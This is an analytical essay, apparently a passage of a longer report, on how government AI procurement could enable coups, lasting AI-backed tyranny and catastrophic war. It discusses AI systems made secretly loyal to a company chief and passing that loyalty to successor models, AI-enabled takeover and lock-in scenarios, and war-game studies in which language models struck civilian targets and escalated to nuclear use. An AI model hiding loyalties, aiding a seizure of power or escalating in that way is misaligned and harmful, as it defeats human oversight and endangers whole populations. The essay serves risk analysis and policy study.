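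Lawmakers would still cast the Assembly's vote, but they would need others to carry it out. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's resolution to end martial law. The official who heard Yoon's calls testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law again. Human soldiers had reason to stop once the vote had passed, but machines would stop only if someone had designed them to respect it.

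Human soldiers are still not a dependable safeguard. Asia Times contrasts Yoon's failure with South Korea's successful self-coups in 1972 and 1980, when enough of the army cooperated. A robot that reliably rejected orders to attack its own country's citizens would have been a better safeguard than the soldiers of 1980, but the worry is who decides which orders it rejects.

### Loyalty to one leader

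Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for a seizure of power, and government contracts bear on each differently. The one closest to the South Korean case is "singular loyalty", where AI systems openly obey one person or a small group above everyone else.

Militaries know that command structures matter, but they might still build AI that could be used to seize power. The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and can plausibly ask for machines that obey the commander-in-chief. It is also hard to specify when a machine should reject an order that a senior officer insists is legal, and in a war or an emergency people may not wait for a good answer. Today's military AI is designed to follow instructions while its human operator is responsible for obeying the law, an arrangement that makes sense only while there is an operator.

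A contract can make it easier to seize power by putting AI in jobs where a person could have refused an order, and by removing the model's own refusals. The Pentagon's draft request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" is worrying for this reason. But such a model would still take instructions from thousands of different users, and a president would need many of them to cooperate. The danger is much greater if one office can instruct every copy at once or overrule the other users. The risk from a contract therefore depends on who controls the whole system, as well as on what the model will refuse.

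A leader would not need robots to seize power with the state's AI. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws against opponents on a scale that was never practical. AI could also replace officials in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission. A contract for office software in a tax or immigration agency may therefore matter more to an executive coup than a contract for an anti-drone gun.

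### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve the government honestly while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues expect detection to become harder as AI takes over AI research. A chief executive could then tell an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which would eventually run military systems.

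A company's secretly loyal model can command an army only if the army installs it, which happens through a government contract. But the sabotage takes place inside the company, possibly years before the government buys anything, so strict tests at the time of purchase may come too late. The government may also be unable to find the hidden loyalty, since the company that put it there may be the only organisation that can.

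### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

The third risk factor is that only a few people have superhuman AI advisers and hackers. If everyone had them, their efforts might roughly cancel out. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can compete. A company that automates its own research might pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Within a project, executives or senior officials could reserve the best models for themselves.

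Exclusive access to the state's AI would help even a leader without a robot army. Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) describes Yoon's attempt as "poorly-planned". He might have done better with expert strategic advice from an AI that nobody else could consult and that would never warn his opponents. Someone with a large enough lead in hacking might also take over military systems that the state had already automated, or secretly build new ones.

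Ordinary contracts add little to the risk that officials use the state's AI to seize power. A government that buys a model the public can also use gains no exclusive advantage, and wide use across agencies spreads the capability among more people. The more worrying contracts give a handful of officials early access to a much stronger model, while the legislature, the courts and outside auditors have nothing equivalent. Secrecy makes this worse because the people left out may not know how far behind they are.

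### From a national coup to an existential catastrophe

If Yoon had succeeded, it would have been a disaster for South Korea, but nobody would have expected him to gain power over the rest of the world. A coup becomes an existential risk only if the country is or becomes dominant, the new regime's power reaches the rest of the world, and its rule lasts.

Whether a coup could lead to dominance over other countries depends on where it happens. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about the country at the frontier of AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future. They suggest that such a country could stop others from developing powerful AI, grow much faster than they do, or invent weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. For this risk, a Pentagon contract matters far more than a similar one with the South Korean army or a German police force.

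The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from seizing the US government to controlling the rest of the world. A dictator in Washington would face other nuclear powers, some with capable AI, and they would have every reason to act before they fell too far behind to resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* spends only a few sentences on how a regime would overcome them. That is reasonable in a report about coups, but calling the result existential requires a much fuller argument.

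There are two reasons not to dismiss the step altogether. The first is that a coup and world domination are not independent. A lead in AI large enough to overpower one's own army might also be large enough to overpower foreign ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup and world domination each have a one-in-ten chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred. If both happen exactly when one AI project gets far ahead of all the others, the chance of both is one in ten. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between.

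The other reason is that permanent tyranny does not require a single world ruler. Davidson and colleagues note that outsiders could prevent lock-in if the coup leaders held only one state, but that states might also sign permanent treaties not to interfere with each other. A few permanent dictatorships bound by such treaties would also be an unrecoverable dystopia.

The report argues that the rulers' control could last because AI systems could keep pursuing their goals far into the future. That assumes the systems share those goals. If the systems were secretly misaligned, the rulers might hold power only until the systems took it from them.

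### How well does the argument hold up in late 2026?

The report says that all three risk factors require AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. By late 2026, AI is closer to that level, but progress has been uneven. The best models are far better at programming, finding security flaws and helping with AI research, the skills most relevant to hidden loyalties and exclusive access. But they still need a good deal of human direction, and no army has robots that could replace its infantry, so clearing a parliament by force still takes soldiers. For now, the more realistic concern is an executive coup in which AI handles surveillance, paperwork and legal manoeuvring while humans supply the force.

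Military caution should slow automation. Generals don't want unreliable weapons, and they would be among the first to lose their jobs or influence to a machine that the president controlled directly. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition with other countries will push militaries to automate anyway, and that people may dismiss warnings about coups as speculative. They also point out that a plotter would not need to automate the whole force. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal to the plotter, if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

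The failure of President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea makes inaction look safer than it is. Soldiers' passivity helped there because Yoon needed those soldiers to act. If he had had a small force of obedient machines to do their work, everyone else's passivity would have helped him.

Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against a hidden loyalty, since one company's compromised systems would face systems from its competitors. The Pentagon chose four companies in 2025, which gives some reassurance. But different contractors' products may rest on the same underlying model, and staff may all end up using whichever AI adviser is best. Having several suppliers also does little to protect against a president whom all their systems obey. The supply chain risk designation for Anthropic showed that a government can punish a supplier that insists on limits, so having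 several suppliers helps less if only the compliant ones remain.

If a group seized power in one country, rival states would be the main obstacle to its ruling the world. But fear of those rivals is also the best argument for rushing AI into the military and for merging the leading companies into one secret national project, and these steps can make a coup at home more likely.

The most important complication is that company leaders may be as dangerous as officials. A chief executive builds the systems and decides who may use them, and the company has no equivalent of the separation of powers. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its workforce and builds a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the company's robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. The scenario is speculative, but it shows why Davidson and colleagues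 want governments to supervise frontier companies closely. A state that has no contact with these companies may have no one who understands what they are building.

Government control is therefore a check as well as a threat, and the same contract term can hinder one kind of power grab and help another. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards around the models it supplies to the Pentagon. If a president wanted to use those models against his opponents, that discretion might be one of the few things in his way. But if a company's own chief executive were seeking power, he would need just that ability to change software inside the military without anyone else's approval.

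## Using AI surveillance to keep power permanently

A group that seizes a state causes an existential catastrophe only if it keeps power more or less forever. The economist Bryan Caplan examines what that would take in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake how people think and behave, whereas ordinary authoritarian ones mostly want obedience. The main examples are the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China, and none of them stayed totalitarian for very long. If such regimes never last, they probably don't belong on a list of global catastrophic risks. But if these ended by luck, a future regime could learn from their mistakes and achieve what Caplan calls stable totalitarianism.

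### How totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that totalitarian regimes did not last longer. Hitler's regime ended after less than thirteen years only because he lost a world war that his generals had wanted him to approach more cautiously. He had no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died.

The Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders came to power, not because the systems worked so badly. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and the country stopped being totalitarian, though it remained a dictatorship. Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union fell apart.

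Gorbachev might easily not have become the Soviet leader. A commentator on Econlib, an economics site, believes the party had already passed him over for older men who soon died, and that if those men had lived a few years longer, a youngish hard-liner could have got the job. Caplan attributes Gorbachev's rise to the other party leaders, who could have considered only hard-liners but didn't make holding power their top priority.

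Caplan argues that reformers kept reaching the top of totalitarian regimes because senior officials could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can try to prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside, as North Korea does. But a country that can't borrow ideas falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually be able to remove its rulers at little risk to themselves.

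Totalitarian regimes would not face this choice if there were no free world. A totalitarian world government could stagnate indefinitely because nobody would overtake it. A handful of totalitarian states could also last if they all stagnated together, as in Orwell's *1984*.

The evidence for this is thin. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point. When he summarised the chapter on Econlib (2005), one reader offered ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years with little to compare it to. But Egypt's rulers could not control daily life as Stalin did, and the country went through many dynasties. Another reader objected that a world government would have no foreign enemy, the usual excuse dictators give for taking emergency powers. That is a good objection to the single world state, but not to Orwell's version, in which three tyrannies keep each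 other going through constant war.

### Which of these failures could surveillance prevent?

| What can end a regime | What happened in the past | What surveillance AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Ended Nazi Germany | Very little, since weapons and industry matter more |
| Revolt | Ended none of the three regimes while their leaders stayed committed | Police could find organisers earlier and with fewer officers |
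| Economic failure | Famine did not topple Stalin or Mao, but poverty demoralised later leaders | Little directly, although spending on surveillance might help the AI industry |
| A split in the elite | Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev | Whoever controls the system could catch plotters, or become one |
| Succession | Brought Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev to power | The regime could screen candidates for private doubts |

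Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so better surveillance would have added little. The greater threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet until they were in charge. Caplan worries more about brain scans that could expose such people, or drugs and genetic engineering that could make a population docile.

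Caplan was writing long before today's language models. Software that reads everything an official has written over twenty years is a crude version of the mind-reading he feared, and it might detect a change of tone that colleagues would miss. But ambitious officials would know about the software and adjust what they wrote. It might not have caught Gorbachev, whose full intentions were still unclear to Caplan two decades after Gorbachev took office.

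Surveillance of the elite also creates a new danger for the ruler. Whoever runs the system learns everyone's secrets, possibly including the ruler's, and so becomes an unusually well-informed rival.

### Evidence from Chinese police contracts

The best data on what a government gains by buying surveillance AI come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of almost three million procurement contracts. They identified 28,023 of these as contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

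Their first finding is that unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Very roughly, 18 extra incidents were followed by 0.7 of an extra contract.

Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local thunder and rain, which affect whether people gather on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China but have no obvious link to what software the police buy. When they counted only the unrest that the weather on those days predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

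It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how strongly unrest responded to weather that tends to bring people out. The response was about a quarter smaller where security agencies already owned one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large with a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras.

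Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. The second finding makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because well-run places have both more software and less unrest. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks.

The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise. With the fullest set of controls, the published standard error implies that the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 54%. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so the places that bought a lot of AI may have differed in some way the controls missed. Censorship also makes news reports a flawed measure of unrest, although the pattern held separately for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

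Reducing protest is also far from making a regime permanent. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. If Caplan is right that committed totalitarians had less reason to fear revolt than any other kind of failure, the study measures AI's effect on a problem they could already handle. The result may matter more for milder governments that would rather prevent protests than shoot protesters.

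The second half of the study may be more relevant to permanence. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first contract from a security agency in a place where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, each of these companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

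This weakens one part of Caplan's dilemma. He expected a closed and repressive state to fall behind, but here the spending on repression helped an advanced industry grow. But the number of software releases is a poor measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as generally small inventions. The companies also operated in an economy that traded with the world, and a hermit state would have to give up that trade.

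### The automated tax agency

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who defended his company's Pentagon deal, worries less about surveillance cameras than about AI doing government office work. He imagines the US government replacing IRS staff with AI, which could let the agency's leaders investigate the president's political enemies on a huge scale. This would not require AI as capable as a Nobel laureate, because Barak thinks current models can do much of the agency's work, or nearly can. It would not require robots either, because the state already has the force to collect the taxes it says people owe.

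Training each AI system to refuse illegal orders might not prevent this, because a single audit or database request looks innocent on its own. An AI system that sees only one file can't work out that the people being audited are all opposition donors, as a human inspector who reads the news might.

The abuse would be much easier to see in the agency's full records. If opposition donors made up 2% of taxpayers but 20% of audits, anyone with the full list could find out by counting, and another AI system could do the count every night. Barak expects AI to make both surveillance and oversight easier. But somebody outside the leader's control has to be able to see the list and act on it. A court or legislature might be able to do so early on, but nobody could under an entrenched regime, and the agency would have no disillusioned staff to leak the list.

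### What it would cost to watch everyone

According to Barak, one per cent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. In a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, the same proportion would be 3.4 million informants, any of whom might gossip or lose faith in the cause.

Suppose that software did the job instead. It reads 20,000 tokens (fragments of text, in this case about 15,000 words) for each person each day, at $0.10 per million tokens:

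- 340 million people × 20,000 tokens = 6.8 trillion tokens a day
- 6.8 million batches of a million tokens × $0.10 = $680,000 a day, or about $250 million a year

That is 73 cents per person per year. US federal agencies have committed almost thirty times as much to the AI contracts in the 2026 data.

The population, the reading load and the price are all assumptions. Ten cents is about what OpenAI and Google charged in 2025 to process input text with their cheapest small models. Those models would miss a good deal of irony and coded language. Generating text costs more than reading it, but a system that only raises flags would write little. A model fifty times as expensive would raise the cost to about $12 billion, which a large state could still afford.

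The calculation leaves out most of the work. The government must first get hold of people's messages and turn their speech into text. It also needs staff to sort through false alarms, make arrests and run prisons. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, there would be 340,000 false alarms to check every day. Even if a brutal regime did not care how many innocent people it punished, punishing more people at random would give everyone less reason to obey.

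Watching only the elite, whose doubts matter most on Caplan's account, would be far cheaper. Reading the same amount of text per person for 100,000 senior officials and officers, with a model that costs $5 per million tokens, would cost about $3.7 million a year. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a regime, which would find it harder to infer what people who are careful about what they say really think.

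### A ruler who needs no successor

Loyalty tests only postpone the problem if every leader eventually dies. Caplan suggests that Stalin and Mao might still be in power today if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists drastically longer healthy lives among the benefits AI research could bring, so the tools to automate a state and to keep its ruler alive might arrive within a few years of each other.

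*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes a more complete solution. Rulers could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can, to carry on their goals instead of relying on heirs.

The first step is to preserve the goals. People forget and reinterpret what their founders wanted, but a computer can keep several copies of the same information and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies of a bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at the next check, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion.

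Even a perfectly preserved text would need interpretation, as communist doctrine did. The rulers could instead store a whole AI system that understands the goals, and start a fresh copy whenever a new question comes up. Other AI systems would run the institutions and check one another for signs of drift. If they were spread over enough places, no ordinary disaster would destroy them all. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military power backed it.

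The claim is about what AGI would make possible, not whether anyone would choose to do it. It also assumes that the machines are aligned with the rulers. But if the technology worked, it would remove most of the weaknesses that Caplan found, such as successors taking over and officials losing faith after a trip abroad. The main remaining threat would be other states.

Caplan's estimates also depend most on the number of independent states. He gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses. Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, but Caplan thought modern communications would prevent any country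 from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. If Bostrom's scenario is more likely than Caplan thought, the estimate should be higher.

### When too little surveillance is the danger

Bostrom has also made the best-known case in favour of surveillance. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, physics might have allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Among billions of people, some would have done so, cities would have become uninhabitable, and nobody could have undone the discovery.

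Punishing people afterwards would not protect against such a technology, so governments would have to stop almost every attempt in advance, and one country's failure could endanger all the others. Bostrom concludes that survival might require extremely effective policing and some form of global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a recording device and AI screens the recordings. He acknowledges that a despot could abuse such a system and does not propose building it now. But if he is right about the urn, a contract that adds to a state's surveillance capacity could reduce existential risk. Unlike extinction, even a very stable tyranny has some chance of ending.

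Some people do want to kill on this scale. The biotechnology chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book describes how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax over Tokyo from a rooftop and sent a team to Zaire, apparently to obtain Ebola. The anthrax attack failed because the cult had neither a dangerous strain nor a good way to spread it, and AI could help a future group with both.

The same chapter describes a way to protect the public without watching everyone. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to screen the orders for dangerous sequences, so only people who buy DNA come under scrutiny. A single company that refuses to screen can defeat this protection, which is Bostrom's problem on a small scale. But licensing every DNA supplier is a much smaller job than monitoring every human being. The case for general surveillance is compelling only for a technology that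 governments can't control through a special ingredient, machine or supplier.

In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could make a greater one more likely. He concedes in the chapter that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But totalitarian movements have always claimed that some terrible danger justified them, and he thinks history shows that moderation and inaction are underrated.

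Totalitarian states were also poor at noticing danger, because subordinates were afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser would have no career to protect, but a dictator might train it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

Bostrom's argument therefore supports some purchases much better than others. It gives anyone who accepts it a good reason to fund the screening of DNA orders. But it could justify letting the police read everyone's messages only if there were evidence that a black ball exists or is likely to come soon.

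### Arming the democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies need military AI so that autocracies cannot dominate them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even if only temporarily, and use it to achieve military superiority. The coalition would keep advanced chips from its adversaries and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he adds that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. This fits Anthropic's decision to supply the Pentagon but refuse to support mass domestic surveillance.

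Caplan's history strengthens the argument. If free countries are the reason totalitarian regimes do not last, the defeat of those countries would remove the most important safeguard against permanent tyranny. A company that refused all defence work for fear of such a tyranny could make one more likely.

The same history is also a reason to be wary of superiority. To keep the safeguard, democracies have to be strong enough that nobody can conquer them. But a lead that let one democracy dictate terms to the whole world would leave no outside check if that country later stopped being democratic. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, but still saw at least a modest probability that it would turn totalitarian.

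Defenders of Amodei's plan can reply that an even balance of power may not be possible if AI improves so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive. They can also say that he proposes a coalition, whose members could restrain each other, though this argument is weaker if one member has nearly all the advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between them. This would sacrifice some speed and secrecy but make it harder for any one government to take control of the others.

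Amodei's argument also covers only some of what governments buy. It applies to software that finds weaknesses in a democracy's power grid before an enemy does, because such software makes the country harder to defeat. But software that profiles the country's own residents does little to deter an invasion, and a future autocrat would inherit it ready to use.

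## Military AI and catastrophic war

Amodei argues for arming the democracies on the assumption that military AI prevents wars by making a country harder to defeat, but it could also help start one. Software might speed up decisions until nobody has time to stop an escalation, mislead the people who control nuclear weapons, or make mass killing cheap. Each of these dangers would come from a different kind of government contract.

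### Less time to stop

US military doctrine often treats a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop faster and more accurately is supposed to win. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall 2025) separates software that helps officers see the battlefield from software that proposes what to do next. Contracts for the second kind matter more for the risk of catastrophic war. One example is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. It uses language models and simulations to draft plans and orders for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and people oversee the results.

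Suppose a patrol boat shoots down another country's drone by mistake. The two governments might have a day to telephone each other. But if software on both sides proposes a reply within a minute, and each commander fears that waiting will let the enemy strike first, the two sides could exchange fire several times before anyone finds out the first shot was an accident.

Faster analysis can also make a crisis safer if commanders use the time it saves to deliberate rather than to act sooner, but a contract can't determine which they do.

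### Nuclear command and warning

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A contract for software that launches missiles is therefore unlikely, but one for the networks that carry warnings and orders is much more plausible. The Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to sort incoming information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

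AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are spending billions on AI, but not to use it in nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to delegate those decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

That is probably right about the order itself. But leaders rely on warning systems when deciding what to do, and attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent system would be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a new system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. About ten in eleven of its alarms would still be false. The system might be a great improvement on the old one, but a leader who had heard that it is almost never wrong could treat its first alarm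 as near-certain proof of an attack.

### Aguirre's argument about autonomous weapons

Mass killing would become cheap if a government ordered large numbers of small drones that recognise people and attack them without anyone's approval. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, calls them weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many people without an army's help. Anti-drone guns such as the Marine Corps' Bullfrog are very different because they are designed to shoot down drones. Aguirre thinks a treaty should probably allow defensive weapons that shoot at missiles and other unmanned objects.

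Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, estimates that a small killer drone might cost $100. If delivery doubles that and half the drones fail, the cost is $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The drones might fit in one shipping container. They could also target people by face, uniform or ethnic group, which might make a government more willing to use them than a nuclear bomb.

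His other main worry is that autonomous weapons will make large wars more likely. A weapon built to fight other autonomous weapons has to be unpredictable to the enemy, which makes it harder for its own side to predict. Opposing autonomous weapons could also react to each other too fast for people to intervene. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2024) adds that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start an offensive war.

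Aguirre puts the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, and the death toll at between one and seven billion. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 (1 billion × 0.5% × 0.1) and 140 million (7 billion × 20% × 0.1). He doubts that replacing soldiers with machines could ever save that many lives.

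Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, had already urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, not to campaign against these weapons. A long reply to Aguirre on the movement's forum disputes his numbers. It argues that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres, and that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles. Drones spreading out over ten kilometres might need half an hour, and by then everyone would have had a phone alert. It adds that building hundreds of thousands of them would take a state's industry, and that in 2020 nobody seemed to be trying. The last point is weaker now, because the war in Ukraine has shown that armies can build cheap explosive drones in enormous numbers, though people still pilot most of them.

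The same critic thinks that governments go to war over national interests, however precise their weapons are, and that an incident is less likely to escalate if the first losses are machines. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades.

Whether autonomous weapons do more harm than good could depend on a small change in the probability of nuclear war. On Aguirre's lowest figures, the expected death toll from nuclear war is 5 million, so the weapons would have to increase its probability by a relative 13% to offset the critic's 650,000. With a 3% chance of a war that kills two billion people, the expected death toll is 60 million, and a relative increase of about 1% would offset the same number. Nobody can estimate a new weapon's effect on the chance of nuclear war to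 within a few per cent. Aguirre therefore has a good reason to take the danger seriously, but he has not shown that the weapons do more harm than good.

Aguirre also argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing much more powerful AI. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, a reader he addresses as Ben expected such a treaty to achieve little in either area and to use up goodwill that governments would need later. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited, since one agreement can make the next easier. Ben also thought powerful AI had a good chance of coming from science or business, where a weapons treaty might be the wrong tool. The most capable systems have so far come from companies, which supports his point about where powerful AI will originate.

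### Language models in charge of nations

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models act in place of national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024), whose work Fujimoto and Benz summarise, tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Models chose each nation's actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

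Drinkall adapted the same code to study which targets models choose. In each of 90 simulations, one model ran six nations fighting an air war over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions. Llama 3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 66.7% of its runs. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a death toll based on three historical attacks. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 deaths early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. These results are mainly evidence about war crimes, but the rising toll suggests that a model's restraint early in a crisis may not last.

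Nuclear weapons are the subject of Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before secretly choosing an action, so a player could bluff. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents. The percentages show how often each model reached a given level in the games it played:

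| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely".

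Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation when they asked for advice on one decision at a time. They put 151 scenarios, in thousands of versions, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models recommended nuclear threats or use at a combined average rate of 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

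GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. Repetition explains some of it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports an actual figure of 95%, so something else about the games must have mattered too.

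League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, may have found part of why AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players found ways to resolve the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis became a nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether goals or free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. If goals are the cause, this is worrying for real use, because a government in a crisis is likely to ask for a settlement on its own terms.

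### From a simulation to a staffed command

The models in these games had powers that no military has given them. In a real command, officers check the intelligence, lawyers can object, allies call, and a president can wait a day before acting. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format leaves out steps such as asking for more information or signalling privately to the other side. They also tested ordinary commercial models, and a military version with its own instructions and documents may behave differently.

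A model's choices may also reflect what people have published about nuclear war more than any judgement about the crisis. Panda and Reddie point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat. Because deterrence depends on it, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration. League and Dawson saw a cruder version of this in Napoleonic war games, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

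For these reasons the games are very weak evidence of how likely a real war is, but some of the findings are still relevant to an officer who uses a model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might reverse the recommendation. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is also a warning that a model can pass a test without time pressure and behave differently under it, when a commander would have the least time to question the model.

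### Venezuela and Iran

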